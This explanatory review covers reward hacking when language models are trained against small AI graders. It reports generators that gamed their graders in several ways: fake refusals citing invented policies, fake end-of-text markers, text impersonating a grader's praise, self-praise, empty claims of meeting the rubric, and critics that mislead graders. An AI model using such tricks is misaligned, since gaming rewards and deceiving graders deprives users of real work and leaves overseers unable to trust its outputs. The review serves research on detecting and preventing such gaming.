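A prediction off by three points earned 0.89, one off by nine points earned 0, and a reply without a valid score earned −1. This second stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed replies from 5–10% to less than 1%. In malformed replies, the model had often repeated itself or never stopped writing.

Liu and colleagues then trained three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, with the grader's expected score as the reward. Reasoning required a lot of computing power. By default, they used 32 graphics cards to train a generator and another 32 to run its reasoning grader.

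### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu and colleagues measured how well the graders agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples before using them. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, shown here multiplied by 100. A value of 87.82 means the observed disagreement was about an eighth of that expected by chance.

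The last column of the table describes how gpt-oss-120b scored the generators as training went on.

| Grader | Reasoning | Agreement | Generators' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | none | 87.82 | fell |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics | none | 89.72 | fell |
| Qwen3-4B | distilled, high effort | 85.94 | rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B | distilled, high effort | 89.34 | rose to a high level |
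| Qwen3-8B | distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | mixed |
| Qwen3-8B | distilled, low effort | 79.88 | fell |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO only | 85.10 | stayed low or fell |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO only | 85.99 | stayed low or fell |

The 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4-billion-parameter grader with reasoning did. Someone choosing between them based on this test would have picked the larger grader, which led to much lower scores.

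The test couldn't predict this because its answers came from the same collection as the graders' training data, and none of the various models that wrote them had trained against these graders. Suppose a grader gives top marks to a kind of bad answer that makes up one in 1,000 outputs. A sample of 738 would contain fewer than one such answer on average, so the mistake would barely affect the agreement figure. But training against that grader can make the rare answer the generator's usual one.

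### Graders without reasoning

Every generator trained against a grader without reasoning eventually gamed it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own grader while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger graders, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter grader. This fits Wang's finding that generators fooled larger graders less deeply than smaller ones from the same family.

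Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which reduces the generator's reward as KL divergence grows. They tested four penalty strengths with the 14-billion-parameter grader and the Llama generator, and the generator gamed the grader at all four.

### Graders with reasoning

The generators trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders seemed to do much better, judging only by their scores from gpt-oss-120b. Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly.

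Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 of the Llama generator's answers by hand and found the same trick throughout. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words about habits to change in order to become successful. The generator refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade such writing. It then added text that made its response appear to have ended, followed by what looked like someone else's assessment, praising the refusal as correct. Finally, it quoted an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

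The written reasoning from gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and the refusal as right, and the model gave the answer a 9. Its instructions already included a check for answers crafted to win a high score, and marked where the answer began and ended. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

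The trick matters for compliance because it gives the grader a false policy. It might work less well on a compliance grader, which has the real policy in its prompt and could compare the two. Liu and colleagues' graders had general scoring rules but no platform policy to check the false one against.

Generators trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning grader still got worse after their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked, but they peaked higher and declined less than generators trained against the same-sized grader without reasoning.

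### High scores on a public benchmark

The deceptive answers also worked on GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model that was not used in training. GPT-4.1 is the grader for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. It compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, which are mostly about software and mathematics. A score of 50% means a tie.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the Llama generator, one trained against the 4-billion-parameter grader that gave scores and the other against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader that compared answers in pairs.

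| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 38.2% |

On these figures, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The scores are corrected for style. Without that correction, the generator trained on comparisons scored 99.2% and 97.2%, above every other model on the list.

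This generator's answers contained repeated self-praise and many false signs that the text had ended. They also restated the user's request, adding requirements that the answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the competing answer for missing them.

Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts require GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging. A similar instruction almost eliminated false approvals in Zhou's mathematics experiment, but this one did not protect GPT-4.1 here. Writing an answer first helps less when the answer under review makes the question appear to be a different one.

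The deception worked less well with other starting models. The two Qwen generators scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the models.

### Why a stronger model is a weak gold standard

When a generator is trained against a small grader, a rise in its scores from a stronger model can mean that its answers have improved or that they exploit a mistake both graders make. Suppose the small grader wrongly approves answers of types A and B, while the stronger model wrongly approves only type B. Researchers would report gaming if the generator learned type A, because its score from the stronger model would fall, but they would mistake type B for an improvement because both scores would rise.

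Distillation may make the second outcome more likely. A small grader that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b makes fewer of its own mistakes but can pick up gpt-oss-120b's, so the generator is left to exploit mostly mistakes that both models make. This would explain why the training that made the scores look best also produced the deceptive answers, although Liu and colleagues didn't test it directly.

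A fall in the stronger model's scores is therefore better evidence of a change in answer quality than a rise. The falls with the non-reasoning graders probably do reflect worse answers. The rises in gpt-oss-120b's scores with the reasoning graders don't show that the answers improved, though the slow rise before step 700 could be partly due to better answers. Checking this would require human ratings at different stages of training, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

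Other training studies in which models supply the gold labels have the same problem. For example, Gao and colleagues' experiments could not detect answers that also fooled the reward model they treated as the true standard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so GPT-4.1's failure on Arena-Hard is weaker evidence about graders from other developers.

### Which parts of the training mattered

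#### Distillation

When Liu and colleagues skipped distillation and trained the reasoning graders with GRPO alone, agreement fell only from 85.94 to 85.10 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 89.34 to 85.99 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The generators' behavior changed much more, and they gamed these graders in much the same way as they gamed graders without reasoning. Writing out its reasoning therefore doesn't by itself protect a grader from gaming.

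Liu and colleagues conclude that the small graders needed access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to be effective. They call a grader effective if it produces generators that gpt-oss-120b scores highly, and the deceptive Llama generator is one of these. A grader trained without that reasoning might simply share fewer of gpt-oss-120b's mistakes, so gpt-oss-120b could detect more of the gaming.

Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on but no fine-tuning did little better. It soon gave the generators higher scores, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement. Many organisations prompt a small chat model to grade, and this test is the closest to that practice.

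#### Reasoning effort

Liu and colleagues distilled three versions of the 8-billion-parameter grader from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. The graders wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring, and their agreement was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34. Generators gamed the low-effort grader most. The medium-effort grader produced better-scoring generators, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they scored lower than those from the high-effort grader.

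Besides using less effort, the low-effort grader trained on fewer examples (about 125,000, versus about 165,000 for the others) and was less accurate to begin with. The medium-effort grader is a better comparison for the GRPO-only grader of the same size, because both had an agreement of 85.99. Their different results are further evidence that agreement is a poor predictor.

#### Rubrics

A rubric could provide some of the benefits of reasoning with less computation, since the same rubric can be reused for every answer to a request. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each instruction and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter grader, which graded without reasoning. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 before fine-tuning and from 87.82 to 89.72 after it. The final figure was the highest of any grader that gave scores.

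The generators still gamed the grader, earning high scores from it while their scores from gpt-oss-120b dropped. The rubrics made the grader better at judging ordinary answers but didn't fix the weaknesses that the generators exploited during training.

#### Comparing answers in pairs

Having graders compare answers didn't prevent gaming either. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter graders to pick the better of two answers, and rewarded each answer according to how many others in its group it beat. The grader without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b in 90.0% of cases, and the one with reasoning in 94.8%. The Llama generator gamed the grader without reasoning in the usual way. Against the grader with reasoning, it learned to produce the deceptive answers that did well on Arena-Hard.

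Comparing answers also takes more computation than scoring them individually. Scoring a group of eight takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes at least 28. Training with comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware.

### Fine-tuned mathematics verifiers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that fine-tuning can create weaknesses even when the grader has an answer key, which Liu and colleagues' graders lacked. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a two-step check. A program first compared the final answer with the reference, and a small model then checked only the answers the program rejected. The second step was there to accept correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference has π/4.

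To build a better verifier, they had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the same answers several times, then trained it on the roughly 20,000 judgments that matched GPT-4o's. After training, the model approved 62% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%. Of the model's approvals, 73% were right, up from 68%.

The fine-tuned verifier was therefore better on both counts, but it did worse in training. After about 450 steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The generator had learned to game the fine-tuned verifier by submitting a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, but it did not game the original verifier.

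The table shows the best result from each training run. The two mathematics columns come from training on different problems, and both give average accuracy over six benchmarks. The science column gives accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model checking rejected answers | Mathematics, first set | Mathematics, second set | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, original | 57.3% | not tested | not tested |
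| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

After training with the fine-tuned verifier, the generator scored slightly below its original 36.4% on science. But general-verifier, which was also fine-tuned and also reasoned in text, improved the results on all three, so fine-tuning doesn't always do damage. The effect depends on which mistakes fine-tuning leaves or adds, and whether the generator finds them.

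#### Testing for known tricks

Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. Fine-tuning the DeepSeek model raised the success rate of answers that opened by claiming to be correct from 21.7% to 35.0%, and that of answers containing instructions to the verifier from 5.3% to 16.1%. It lowered the success rate of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, but gibberish was one of the two tricks the generator later used. A lower success rate in such a test therefore doesn't guarantee that a generator won't exploit the trick.

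The original DeepSeek model also approved many fake answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that their generator wasn't strong enough to exploit this. Lyu and colleagues compared the same two verifiers using the same starting generators, which they had seeded with fake answers. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted two of the planted fakes on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, generators gamed the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one.

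A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers did not show how well it resisted fakes, because ordinary answers contain almost no fakes. Across 24 runs, that accuracy was worse than chance at predicting which fakes the generators would exploit (AUC 0.379).

### When a direct verdict holds up

Among verifiers that check mathematics against an answer key, the most robust gave a verdict without reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested two xVerify models, which are fine-tuned to output only a judgment. The 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted at most 0.4% of the fake answers in each of the six main categories. When the 3-billion-parameter version supplied the rewards for training a generator, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the generator kept improving. Lyu and colleagues' generators never gamed the smaller version either.

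Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A fake answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which can't happen to a verifier that writes none. Training on a simple right-or-wrong choice may also teach a model to ignore style. But xVerify also differs from the other verifiers in its training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning graders also gave direct verdicts, and generators gamed all of them. The answer key probably explains much of this difference, since a grader of essays doesn't have one. Grading against a written policy falls between the two. Checking whether a required warning is present is close to comparing answers, so a direct verdict may be enough. Judging whether advice suits a customer's circumstances is closer to grading an essay, where a grader without reasoning was easy to game and one with reasoning could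 still be gamed with a better argument.

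## Do detailed rubrics prevent gaming?

Detailed rubrics don't prevent gaming. In experiments from 2026, generators learned to exploit graders' mistakes in applying a rubric, and to meet the criteria while their answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. Most of these rubrics listed what a good answer to one medical or science question should contain. None was a fixed policy for all outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about compliance.

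### From a policy to a reward

Here is an invented policy for a shop's chatbot: "When a customer asks about a refund, state the 30-day limit and what happens after it. Link to the refund form. Never promise a refund." A designer could split it into three criteria, with a negative weight for promising a refund.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the 30-day limit and what happens after it | 5 |
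| Links to the refund form | 2 |
| Promises a refund | −3 |

The grader answers yes or no to each. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the answers like this, ignoring the minus signs:

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

A reply that states both facts, links to the form and promises nothing scores (5 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 1. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. An empty reply scores 0.3 under the first formula, because it promises nothing, and 0 under the second. The choice of formula can therefore change which replies pass a fixed threshold. It doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because for any one rubric the first score equals the second multiplied by a constant, plus another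 constant.

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) was an early use of this approach for a safety policy. A language model judged whether short statements about each response were true, such as that it contained an apology or sounded judgemental, and the results became part of the training reward.

### Two ways to earn points without complying

Suppose the chatbot states the 30-day limit, links to the form and promises nothing, but doesn't say what happens after 30 days. It hasn't met the first criterion, so it should score 0.5. A grader that accepts half the criterion and gives it 1 has made a grading error.

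Another reply meets every criterion but falsely says that the shop refunds opened software. The grader gets all three verdicts right, and the reward is 1 because no criterion covers false statements, which is a rubric gap.

A more accurate grader would correct the score of the reply that left something out, but not the score of the reply with the false claim. Correcting that score would require a new criterion and a grader that knows the shop's refund terms.

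### Grading errors

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model in its family, graded the answers in some runs, and gpt-oss-120b graded them in others. Three large models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

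Before training, the researchers compared several graders with the majority verdict of this panel.

| Grader | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
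| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The "wrongly credited" columns show shares of all judgments, so they understate the false approval rate. If the untrained generator met about 30% of the criteria, as the panel's scores suggest, GPT-4o-mini approved roughly 15% of the unmet medical criteria and 28% of the unmet science ones.

Every 25 steps during training, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science.

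The scores are better evidence of gaming than a rising share, which also occurs when real improvements run out and the number of errors stays the same. In the medical run, the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the same generator rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The generator trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

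By these measures, the weaker grader still did more good than harm, unlike most of the small graders in Wang's mathematics experiments. On a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human expert graders about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may reflect ordinary disagreement between good graders.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run using generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters, keeping GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The share of rejected new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger generators didn't make this form of gaming noticeably worse.

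#### What the grader missed

Language models sorted 53,447 of these errors by cause. In 36%, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, as in the refund example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the required reason or qualification. In most of the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but never made the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions from each cause were nearly the same.

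The most common error, at 33%, was counting an "A and B" criterion as met when only one half was. Splitting such criteria in two should reduce this error, though the study didn't test that.

#### A warning sign that needs no grader

Running three large models at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that uses only the generator. The generator writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure compares the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the two probabilities get closer, the generator is learning to answer as if the rubric were in its prompt.

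This measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score within each run, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no use for deciding when to stop training.

### Rubric gaps

The same study also tested a case where the grader applies the rubric well. The three panel models compared answers from the medical generator trained against gpt-oss-120b with answers from the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. On 304 of the 432 questions that remained after excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained generator's answers when judging with the rubric and the original model's when judging without it.

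Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of false claims also rose.

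The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The models rating without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. The generator had developed these same faults. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. No human experts compared the answers.

Better grading reduced the drop in ratings but didn't eliminate it. GPT-5.4's overall rating of medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

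A compliance rubric may have the opposite imbalance, because many policies consist mainly of prohibitions. A generator could then score well by saying very little.

### Quality plus bias plus noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

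In the earlier calculation about repeated calls, the bias was the same for every output. GRPO cancels such a bias by subtracting the group's average score. Gaming requires a bias that depends on the output's content. If a grader adds 0.3 to any answer that praises itself, a self-praising answer with a true quality of 0.5 scores 0.8 on average and beats a plain answer with a true quality of 0.7. Gaming here means that the average bias rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

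Nobody can observe the two parts separately in a real grader, so Wang and colleagues built a test system, CHERRL, with a bias they chose. One Qwen3.5-27B model scored each answer against the rubric, and another added 0.5 if it found a particular feature. Neither is a small grader. They trained the generator, Qwen3-4B, on either general instructions or the health questions from HealthBench.

Four features were each tested on both tasks, and gaming developed in six of the eight runs. Gaming counted as starting at the step when the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds.

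| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Start of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or polite phrases | Health | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Certain words, such as "feel free" | Health | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Certain words, such as "empower" | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| A fixed three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

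The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in good answers with the odds in poor ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Features with low ratios took longer to spread, probably because training for quality didn't also reinforce them. But there were only six runs, and some features may have spread sooner because they were more common at the start. Lyu and colleagues found that initial frequency helps determine which weakness a generator exploits first.

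Self-praise did the most harm, and it appeared so late that a 400-step trial run would have missed it. On HealthBench, the generator scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. With bonuses for the other two features it exploited on health questions, it scored 43.2 and 44.4, so gaming removed most of the normal improvement. Its Arena-Hard results were often nearly unchanged and would not have revealed the problem.

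CHERRL makes gaming easier to study than it would be in practice, because the bonus was large and the feature almost always triggered it. The "true quality" in these runs is also only an ordinary grader's score, which has its own biases.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to look for gaming in training records. It could read the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. Its estimates of when gaming began were off by an average of 20 steps. All six runs contained gaming, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

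### Answers that claim to comply

*OPD Before RL* describes a bias towards self-praise that nobody had deliberately introduced. A small Qwen2.5 generator first learned from the answers of a larger model instructed to maximise the rubric score. It then trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. Increasingly, it claimed that its answers were correct instead of answering the questions. For one derivation in statistical physics, it described the steps without carrying them out, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this response full marks, but gave only 0.648 to one with actual formulas from a differently trained generator.

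After 600 steps, the researchers searched 4,096 answers for such claims and flagged 3,082. The same grader then rescored the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

| Scoring | Average over all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.8297 |
| After regrading the flagged answers | 0.4224 |
| After also checking the quotes | 0.4040 |

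The quote check removed credit if the quote was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. The other 1,014 answers kept their original scores, so the flagged answers lost an average of 0.57 points each.

Qwen3-32B could therefore recognise many empty answers, but did so only when given the extra instructions. Liu and colleagues had less success with gpt-oss-120b, which kept accepting invented policies after they added rules against the trick. A rubric may work better than such rules because it asks for specific content, and a grader can check whether that content is there.

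Some of the drop could come from stricter grading of answers that also contained real content. The researchers report that regrading barely changed the score of a generator that was prepared differently, from 0.894 to 0.889, but they regraded only 1.7% of its answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the stricter prompt would prevent gaming by a generator trained against it.

In another run, the larger model's instructions asked for a complete answer and didn't mention maximising the score. This led the generator trained on these answers to a different trick, writing outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

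Asking the grader for quotes works for rules that require something, such as the refund deadline, but doesn't help with prohibitions, because an output that complies contains nothing to quote.

### Removing criteria at random

A criterion that earns points at every training step gives the generator a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the target by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. It grades all answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

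Dropping criteria at random makes the reward for a trick that satisfies only one criterion more erratic, though the average stays the same. With ten equally weighted criteria, meeting one earns a tenth of the reward. If half the criteria are dropped, meeting that one earns a fifth half of the time and nothing otherwise. An answer that is better on most criteria still wins fairly steadily. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established it as the mechanism.

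GPT-4o-mini graded the Qwen3 generators during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a stronger reference grader. The table shows the reference scores on health and science questions from other datasets. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Generator | Questions | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Health | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
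| 4B | Health | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | Health | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other, but it only slowed the decline. In every row, the late score with dropout is below the peak without it, so stopping at the peak would have worked better than dropout. The peak scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of many measurements. Finding the peak also requires a reference grader, and Claude cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

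Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria as a group, which raises that chance to 50%. It improved the reference score further at the same dropout rate.

Randomly removing rules from the rubric could be risky if a policy has rules that a generator must never break, because the generator isn't penalized for breaking a rule at training steps that omit it. A designer could keep those rules in the rubric at every step, but the generator could then learn to game them.

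### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find rubric gaps before a generator does. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacking model writes a bad answer that is meant to satisfy the whole rubric.
2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that it has a serious defect.
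3. A repair model changes the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the change if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

For a question about the capital of France, one bad answer named Paris but placed it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, and the repaired rubric also checked its location.

As a test, GPT-4.1-mini used the rubrics to pick the better of two answers in nine public test sets. Accuracy was 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics, 74.0% with the best earlier method and 77.1% with RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects and didn't write an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (on one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so most of the gain came from better criteria.

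Training results also improved, by amounts that depended on the generator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general answers and corrects for length, Qwen2.5-3B won 18.2% of comparisons after training with unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training with repaired ones. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 41.7% to 42.4%.

These results are weak evidence about gaming. The researchers call their evidence on it indirect, and GPT-4.1, which judged the trained generators, also gave very high scores to Liu and colleagues' deceptive generators.

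A written policy would suit this kind of repair because one rubric serves every output, so the work doesn't have to be repeated for each one. But the policy's owner would have to review each successful attack. If a bad output passes the rubric but breaks the policy, the designer split the policy into criteria badly and can correct them. If the output complies with the policy as written, the policy itself has to change, and that shouldn't be left to a repair model.

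## Which training methods reduce gaming?

Training a generator together with a critic has the best evidence of reducing gaming, but most of that evidence comes from one study of mathematics that did not disclose the grader's size. Retraining the grader on its mistakes, using several graders and limiting how far the generator can change each reduce some kinds of gaming but not others. None of the experiments in this section used a written policy.

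### Debate training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a generator of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on another model's verdicts.) The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen. The paper doesn't give the grader's parameter count, so it counts as small here only because it is in the bottom tier of its family. The grader could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

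The training is a game between the generator and a critic:

1. The generator reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The grader reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
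4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the shared model in both roles.

The critic gets a higher reward when the grader rejects a solution, so it learns to point out errors the grader would otherwise miss. A wrong but plausible solution should then get a lower reward than it would without a critic. The training uses no gold labels, and users of the finished model see only the generator's first answer.

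#### What "45% performance gap recovered" means

Kenton and colleagues compared this game with training on the grader's verdicts alone and with training on the answer key. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on the validation problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.63% |
| Grader with critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

The gap recovered is the critic's gain as a share of the gain from having the answer key:

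(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The gain is therefore only about two percentage points. The 45% is also uncertain because the answer-key figure comes from a single run, compared with three runs for the grader alone and four with a critic.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked. With the grader alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth stayed about the same. Training with the critic is therefore safer, because it depends less on stopping at the right step.

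The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs they were compared with, and only about half of each batch went to solutions, so slower training could explain part of the delay in gaming.

In the runs without a critic, the gamed answers looked more like those of Liu and colleagues' deceptive generator than the ordinary mistakes in Wang's experiments. The generator in these runs inserted comments impersonating the grader or a critic in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. It also wrote that problems were flawed. The grader's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator did not learn to insert such comments, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

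#### How the critic games the grader

The critic's reward scheme is flawed because, when a solution is correct, the critic can get a higher reward only by misleading the grader. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and the critic often followed it early in training. By late training, it rarely acknowledged that a solution was correct, whichever prompt it was given.

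In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's texts grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the grader favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs. This is probably because the generator could learn little from its rewards when it lost whether it was right or wrong.

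Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse but also leaves it less room to explain a subtle error. At 150 words, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because its only purpose is to improve the generator's first answer, but they consider its gaming one of the method's main drawbacks.

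A more truthful critic may be hard to train. Kenton and colleagues used gold labels to reward the critic for convincing the grader of the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model quickly learned to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself, so persuading the grader seems to be the hard part.

#### Costs and failed alternatives

Debate training takes more steps to reach its peak, and every step requires critiques as well as solutions. The two roles can also interfere with each other because they share one model. Using separate models would double the memory needed.

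Simpler changes did worse than training on the grader's verdicts alone. Generators gamed the grader faster when the grader chose the better of two solutions. When generators had to write in short numbered steps, their accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Debate with a critic that was not trained alongside the generator did no better than having no critic.

Gaming developed faster when training used only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a grader's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A team with few training prompts may therefore have less time before gaming begins.

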